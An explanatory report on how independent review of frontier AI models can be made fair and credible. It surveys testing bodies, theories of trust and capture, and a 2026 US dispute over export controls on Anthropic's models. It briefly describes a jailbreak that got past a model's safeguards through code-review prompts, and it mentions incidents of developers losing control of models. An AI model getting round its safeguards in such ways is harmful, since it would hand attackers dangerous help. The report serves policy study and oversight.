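# How to make AI model review fair and credible

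## What AI model review is and what it takes to trust it

AI model review is the testing and assessment of an artificial intelligence model by someone other than its developer, to inform decisions about the model's release or use. The reviewer may be a government office, a nonprofit or a private auditor. Most reviews concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because these might help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The practice is only a few years old. In November 2024, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint pre-release evaluation of one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to the British institute's *Blog*. By May 2026, the American body had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security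 Testing*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### How a review works

A review normally begins when the developer gives evaluators access to the model, before or after release. NIST reports that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators want these versions so they can measure how much harm the model could do, because a model that refuses to write a working attack looks much like one that can't. A full review also tests the safeguards themselves. Evaluators try to get dangerous help from the model with its protections on, to see how hard a misuser would have to work.

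*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an example of review results. The British and American government testing bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the assessment on July 23, a week after the model came out. One part measured how far the model could get toward a working attack on each of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) as of June. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

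The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the path in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is probably a better measure of the gap. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a real target.

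The evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, which also affects how to read its capability scores. They had switched off the safeguards of the US closed models but tested Kimi K3 without modification. If it had refused, its low scores might have reflected refusals more than a lack of ability.

Findings then go to whoever can act on them, often the developer. NIST (2025) describes security improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the two governments' evaluators found problems in their systems. Findings also go to ministers and officials, and sometimes to the public. In the Kimi K3 case, the report appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. The evaluators were informing other people's decisions and made none about the release themselves.

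### Testing, auditing and authorizing

People use "review" for three activities that need different skills and different powers.

Testing a model means measuring what that particular model does under stated conditions, and the result is only as good as those conditions. For example, the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability, so two honest laboratories with different limits can report different results for the same model. A result also becomes outdated as the developer updates the model or users find better ways to use it.

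Auditors examine the developer. They read a company's risk policies, interview staff and check records to find out whether the company does what it has promised, such as reporting incidents or guarding its unreleased models against theft. Audits and model tests cannot replace each other, because a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model and a company with poor security can produce a harmless one.

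Authorizing means deciding whether a model may be sold to anyone, only to certain customers, or not at all. It requires legal authority and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable for what benefit, which no measurement can supply. Britain's institute avoided this role early on. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe".

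Testing can become authorization without anyone passing a law. If a government tests a model before release and the company waits for the result, a good result works as a clearance, meaning a formal or informal finding that the model may be released. This matters because a test has to be accurate, but a decision that keeps a product off the market also has to rest on rules the company could have known, and the company needs some way to contest it.

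### The main bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation, pro-science." In autumn 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (hereafter still CAISI). The new name follows a September 29 order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

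CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. That brought the number of US developers in the program to five. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, joint research and testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. CAISI can report what it finds, but a voluntary agreement gives it no power to hold a model back. It was already unclear that week whether the wider government would use the findings to do so. Axios noted reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, and Executive Order 14409 now singles out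 models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the British government with more than a hundred technical staff. It has been part of the Cabinet Office since 2026. It tests leading models before and after launch and publishes much of what it learns, including evaluations of named American and Chinese models. It too relies on developers' voluntary collaboration, though the minister for AI promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

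The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American testers, it is backed by a statute. The Act empowers the Commission to evaluate a model, demand changes and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on October 9, 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

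METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-known outside evaluator, meaning a private or nonprofit tester separate from the developer and the government. It measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a human would need to do them. It has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models, several of them before release. It has no legal powers and sees only what companies agree to show it.

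Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are so far only a proposal. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill, would have the federal government license these private auditors to assess the largest AI developers. According to the sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would increase with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, under one national standard in place of differing state rules. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees the same day, with no later step as of early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

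### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures *A Question of Trust* and in later work, that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. Governments that set up review bodies usually state a simpler aim, which is that people trust the results. Trust is an attitude that one person gives or withholds, while trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, which O'Neill takes to consist of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Either can exist without the other. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, although he was not trustworthy. To place trust well, people need evidence they can use to judge who deserves it. O'Neill doubted that more disclosure is enough, because a flood of documents that no outsider can assess may leave people no better able to judge, and more suspicious.

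A poll showing public confidence in a body that reviews AI models is weak evidence that the body is any good, since most people have never seen its work. But even a competent body gives outsiders no reason to believe it if it shows them none of its work.

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept decisions that go against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and this mattered more than how likely they thought punishment was. Their sense of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly, more than on whether they had won. The elements of this procedural fairness include a chance to state one's case, a neutral decision-maker who applies the rules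 consistently, respectful treatment and a way to correct mistakes.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI companies. Tyler's respondents were individuals, many with small matters at stake, while a corporation facing the loss of a product launch has lawyers and shareholders who care about the outcome. Fair procedure still seems likely to help, at least because a company can plan around a rule it dislikes more easily than around arbitrary decisions. But O'Neill's distinction makes Tyler's finding uncomfortable, because if fair treatment makes people accept decisions, a courteous and well-organized review body could win acceptance even if its tests were poor.

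In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of another way review can go wrong, which later writers call regulatory capture. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A rule that is worth a fortune to a few firms costs each member of the public very little, so the firms organize and lobby while the public hardly notices. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads had less to fear from truck competition.

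The theory fits AI in some respects. There are only a handful of frontier developers, they have a great deal at stake, and reviewers depend on them for access. They also employ many of the experts. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director who between them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their backgrounds are not evidence of capture, and it is hard to see who else could do these jobs, but they do mean that a reviewer's good character is not much of a safeguard by itself. Capture could also make reviews stricter, since an established developer might welcome a demanding review if smaller rivals could not afford it.

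### What developers, users and foreign governments need

Developers need to know in advance what evaluators will test and what result would cause trouble. They need confidentiality, since an unreleased model with its safeguards removed is about the most sensitive thing such a company owns. They also need to know that their competitors face the same treatment. In return, they get more public trust than they could earn through their own tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, its statement on its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, gives building "public trust and confidence" as one purpose of the work.

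Users, whether a hospital buying a system or a person with a chatbot, cannot test a frontier model themselves and have to rely on somebody who has. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which a US federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets standards. A car buyer can look up what the agency tested and how the car did. For an AI clearance to be as useful, users would have to know which version of the model the evaluators tested and for which dangers. It would also have to be possible for a model to fail, because a pass that every model gets gives users no information.

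Foreign governments are in a position somewhat like the user's, but they also have to worry about the reviewer's motives. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the British technology secretary said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work. But a government relying on another country's review needs assurance that the review does not serve trade or intelligence aims, and CAISI's description of its job makes that assurance hard to give. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating American and adversary systems and working with the intelligence community on evaluation methods. The same list includes a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies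 by foreign governments." Another government could consider CAISI's measurements excellent and still wonder which of these duties a given finding served.

These needs conflict even when everyone behaves well. Suppose CAISI tests an American model before release, with the safeguards off, in a classified facility, alongside evaluators from other agencies. The May 2026 agreements allow all of this, and there are good technical reasons for it. The developer's secrets are fairly safe. Users learn only that the company released the model. A foreign government learns that American security officials saw early what the model can do without safeguards, perhaps including attacks on software its own ministries run, and it has no way to check the result. Publishing everything would satisfy users and the foreign government, but would also give attackers a guide and show developers exactly what to train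 for. According to techUK, UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential for the second reason, to prevent manipulation of its tests. A review body can ease the conflict by publishing what it tests for and its thresholds while keeping the test questions secret, but outsiders still have to take its word for the scores.

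## The United States in 2026, a review without public rules

The conflict between a reviewer's secrecy and everyone else's need to check the review became a practical problem in the United States in the summer of 2026. Within a month, the government forced one leading AI developer to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to delay a public launch. It had not yet finished its rules for reviewing such models, and it kept them private once they were finished.

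### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order followed the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more, so they could repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) is the source for this history and the fullest account of what happened next.

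Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to produce two things, a deadline that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts at August 1. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The section does not mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about a designation. The section covers only cyber risk, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

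The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defenses.

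The 30 days are counted back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners," although press accounts usually describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer could follow the order exactly and still wait much longer than a month to sell its model. The order also sets no deadline for the government's answer and does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly.

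Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not have created such a requirement by this order, because that would take an act of Congress or an existing statute, and the order invokes none. But the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes. Another clause denies everyone any right to enforce the order in court, and a third preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

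### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Sources on Anthropic's side gave two accounts of the government's position on the release. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved it. A source in Axios'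 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, report that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon declined to discuss the details. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that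 administers export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026), but he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

The two sides describe Friday, June 12 differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details. Anthropic says a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

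Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without a Commerce license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026), which obtained a copy of the order. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export," so the order also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic says it shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company's explanation is plausible, given the product's mass audience and the few hours' notice.

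The reasons for the restrictions are harder to establish. According to Bloomberg, Lutnick gave no basis for why they were necessary, though he cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he named a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both reports can be true if Lutnick named a danger that the law recognizes but offered no facts to show it existed. Other explanations reached the public only through the press. They included the jailbreak and what a source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic's "lack of seriousness." *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also listed fears of unauthorized Chinese access among the reported causes.

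The jailbreak alone does not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to chosen partners. A dispute over those partners might explain it. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If the Post is right, Amazon's report may have prompted a step that some officials already wanted, but no official account confirms this or rules it out.

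### What the jailbreak could do

In its defense, Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. By June 30, the company had tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny attackers anything in the Amazon report. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

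Anthropic has some outside support, though less than it might seem. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company, but their signatures do not show that anyone repeated the test.

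This dispute should have been unusually easy to resolve, because an evaluator could give the same tasks to a jailbroken Fable 5 and another available model to see what an attacker could do only with Fable 5. CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could have published the comparison without the prompts. When the committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce and cited CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong." CAISI may never publish its own account of those tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story reporting that officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order takes effect.

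### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by June 14, but the talks had stalled by June 16. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many specialists think no developer can currently meet.

The government first eased the controls on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Mythos 5 could go to a list of named organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These included major US firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The model with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, to users the government had approved. This fits a concern about who had access at least as well as a concern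 about jailbreaks. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." He also mentioned that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," without saying what that meant.

On June 30, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and access returned the next day. He officially attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say in either statement what had changed.

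Anthropic gave more detail. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding work. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. It is unknown whether any of these steps was a condition of getting the models back, so a competitor hoping to avoid the same treatment would have to guess which ones had satisfied Commerce.

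### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's first concession, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials had to approve access case by case, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI said government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

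An official said the June 12 directive was specific to Anthropic's response and the government was unlikely to extend it to other companies, according to a headline summary in The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. That held in a narrow sense, since OpenAI described a request and no export controls. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the GPT-5.6 case that Anthropic had not been a special case.

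### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, staff from more than ten companies went over the framework at the White House. Gao reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been fully complete.

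Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only companies in the process would see the framework's details. The order does not classify the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners. It does classify the benchmarking process, and the threshold is classified too. Asked about the framework, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," but did not say what harm publication would do.

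Some of the policy's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy said it would exempt open-weight models. The executive order makes no such exception, since it defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities and not by how the developer distributes it. The exemption matters little while open models remain less capable than the best closed ones. If an open model crosses the threshold, the exemption will matter a great deal, because nobody can recall published weights and only a review before release could prevent harm. Gao describes the exemption as applying for now.

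It is also unclear who is in charge of AI oversight. The White House had not made any one official responsible, and Gao names three who share the lead: National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to ask for the criteria for assessing models and question the basis for the controls on Anthropic.

Pressure to publish the framework has grown since then. By September 9, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the text, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and there is now a lawsuit to obtain it. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point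 plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, and calls the arrangement self-regulatory. The framework was still unpublished on October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether this is licensing

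Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, thinks the United States now has a licensing system that nobody voted for. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that he had seen the order from the start as an involuntary preapproval regime and that the events of June had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, not even the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion. He grants that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

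The administration says that the framework is voluntary, that the order disclaims licensing, and that the June directive responded to a particular risk. Two of its own officials have weakened that position by describing what a licensing system needs, a requirement to get permission and a penalty for going ahead without it. One told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, but that anything at that level or above would need to go through the administration. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that any company thinking of skipping the order's voluntary process is now aware of them.

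How far the claim of de facto licensing holds depends on the period. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic was under an actual license requirement, which Lutnick imposed in writing. OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6, although no known rule required it to seek any. For later models, the claim is an inference. Any American company with a closed model at Mythos level would probably now ask for approval first, but outsiders cannot check whether the government has delayed or refused any such model. The arrangement does not appear to cover less capable models or, for now, open-weight models, so "licensing" does not describe US policy on AI models as a whole.

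An ordinary licensing law would also tell applicants what they must show, how long the agency has to answer and where they can appeal. The directive has a much weaker legal basis. Export control specialists told Reuters that customers generally use AI models remotely, which the export regulations do not control, and one said that Commerce had never before used this power from a 2018 law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the directive's legal ground "very shaky." According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce could hardly have relied on its list of controlled items, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

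### The case for speed and secrecy

A serious argument supports what the government did. A model at Mythos level can find flaws that human experts have missed for decades, and if someone had found a jailbreak that fully unlocked this ability, every day of public access would have helped attackers. Ordinary rulemaking takes months. The kind of letter Lutnick used can go out without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which suits an emergency. Keeping the benchmark secret also has a purpose, since foreign intelligence services could learn from a published threshold what level of attack worries the NSA, and developers would learn how to score just below it. Some critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic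 itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

The argument supports an emergency power and a classified test. It gives much less support to an unpublished framework, because the government could state who decides, how long they have and what they must tell the developer without revealing any test questions. Urgency could also excuse a letter without reasons on June 12, but the emergency was over by June 30, and Commerce still gave a one-sentence explanation. Keeping details from the developer doesn't help much in an emergency either, since engineers cannot fix a flaw that officials describe only as a national security threat. In the government's defense, Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Anthropic probably knew more than its account of the 1 p.m. call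 suggests.

### Failures shown and failures feared

The record shows some clear failures. The government restricted two models seven weeks before its own deadline for setting a threshold, so Anthropic could not have known what level of capability would lead to restrictions. Nor could the company rely on testing before release, because the government took part in tests of Fable's safeguards and then forced the model off the market three days after launch. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. The directive also cut off people it was not aimed at, including American customers and allied organizations that had been using the models for defense. Developers also have unequal information, because three large labs commented on the draft framework while companies not invited to the August meeting did not know what the draft contained.

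The evidence does not settle whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. The GPT-5.6 case is some evidence against retaliation, since OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to wait. The government treated OpenAI more gently, with a 12-day staged release compared with 18 days of export controls, but OpenAI had agreed to the government's request before launching, while Anthropic had already launched and resisted withdrawing.

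The economic harm is mostly a forecast. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that labs earn back their costs in the few months when a model is at the frontier, so each week of delay hurts. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Both effects are plausible, but two interruptions of less than three weeks are too short to show lasting harm of either kind. Stan's claim that secrecy favors incumbents has more support because access to the rules is unequal, although no smaller company has yet been shown to have lost business as a result.

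Conner presents his worst cases as hypothetical. A president could make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor his family had invested in. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the rules for choosing partners are secret, so an outsider who saw a suspicious choice could not tell whether it broke them.

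## Making the review body independent of government and industry

Because the American framework is secret, outsiders have to rely more on the people who run the tests. They can still ask whether the testers could report an unwelcome result without losing their jobs. A review body is independent if nobody who stands to gain or lose from a result controls its money, staff, appointments or instructions. Developers want their models on the market. Governments want to stay ahead of foreign rivals and avoid embarrassment, and a ministry that promotes the AI industry may want the same result as the developer.

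Seven choices largely determine how exposed a public body is to these pressures.

| Choice | What it protects against | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A minister abolishing or redirecting the body by announcement | Its duties change without a vote in the legislature |
| Appointment and removal of the head | Leaders picking or firing a head for loyalty or for expected findings | A head leaves suddenly and nobody gives a reason |
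| Term length | A head who has to please someone every month to stay | Short tenures, long vacancies, acting heads |
| Budget source | A funder punishing a finding | Cuts after bad news, or reliance on developers for computing power |
| Reporting line | Officials changing a result before anyone else sees it | Instructions that leave no record, reports that stop appearing |
| Staff pay | Dependence on developers for expertise | Unfilled technical posts, staff on loan from companies |
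| Later employment | Evaluators going easy on a future employer | Staff joining a developer soon after testing its models |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent cause, but an innocent explanation is less likely when several appear together. CAISI has shown most of them since the spring of 2026.

### CAISI's legal basis and its directors

CAISI exists at the discretion of the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick needed only a Commerce Department press release to remake its predecessor in 2025. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law lists the center's duties, and neither federal agencies nor developers have to listen to it. Two steps the government took in 2026 also required no change in the law. In May, the department removed the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, the administration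 stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, although the joint report with the British on Kimi K3 still came out in July.

Two bills would establish CAISI by statute. The House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). If either became law, a secretary could no longer abolish CAISI simply by announcing it. But even under such a law, the reports would have stopped in June unless it also required publication.

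CAISI has had three heads since April. The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that some attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account, saying the department had decided to move in a different direction (The Daily Signal, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months, with no public reason given (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

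Burns's removal is the more worrying of the two departures. Although there is a fair argument against letting a developer's former employee run the tests of that developer's models, the department knew his work history when it chose him, and he could have recused himself from work on Anthropic. With no fixed term and no rule on removal, any director who gets into a dispute with the White House has to expect the same treatment.

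### Money and staff

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for CAISI, the figure ABC News gives in an Associated Press report from November 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and Transformer put the budget at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because they include a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government IT. The $10 million loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so $10 million is the better guide to the center's regular income.

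Comparisons with Britain vary for a similar reason. The AP puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two reports roughly agree on what Britain spends. A supporter of the Senate bill claimed in a statement from Senator Todd Young's office that UK AISI has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. That looks too high. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at a little more than three times CAISI's.

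An underfunded review body is more likely to depend on the companies it tests. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. After the June controls, Anthropic promised computing power for government evaluators' research. IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST foundation, through which industry and philanthropies could pay for activities such as fellowships. A developer may honestly want a competent tester, but an evaluator that relies on a developer for computing power has a reason to hesitate over a finding that might end the arrangement.

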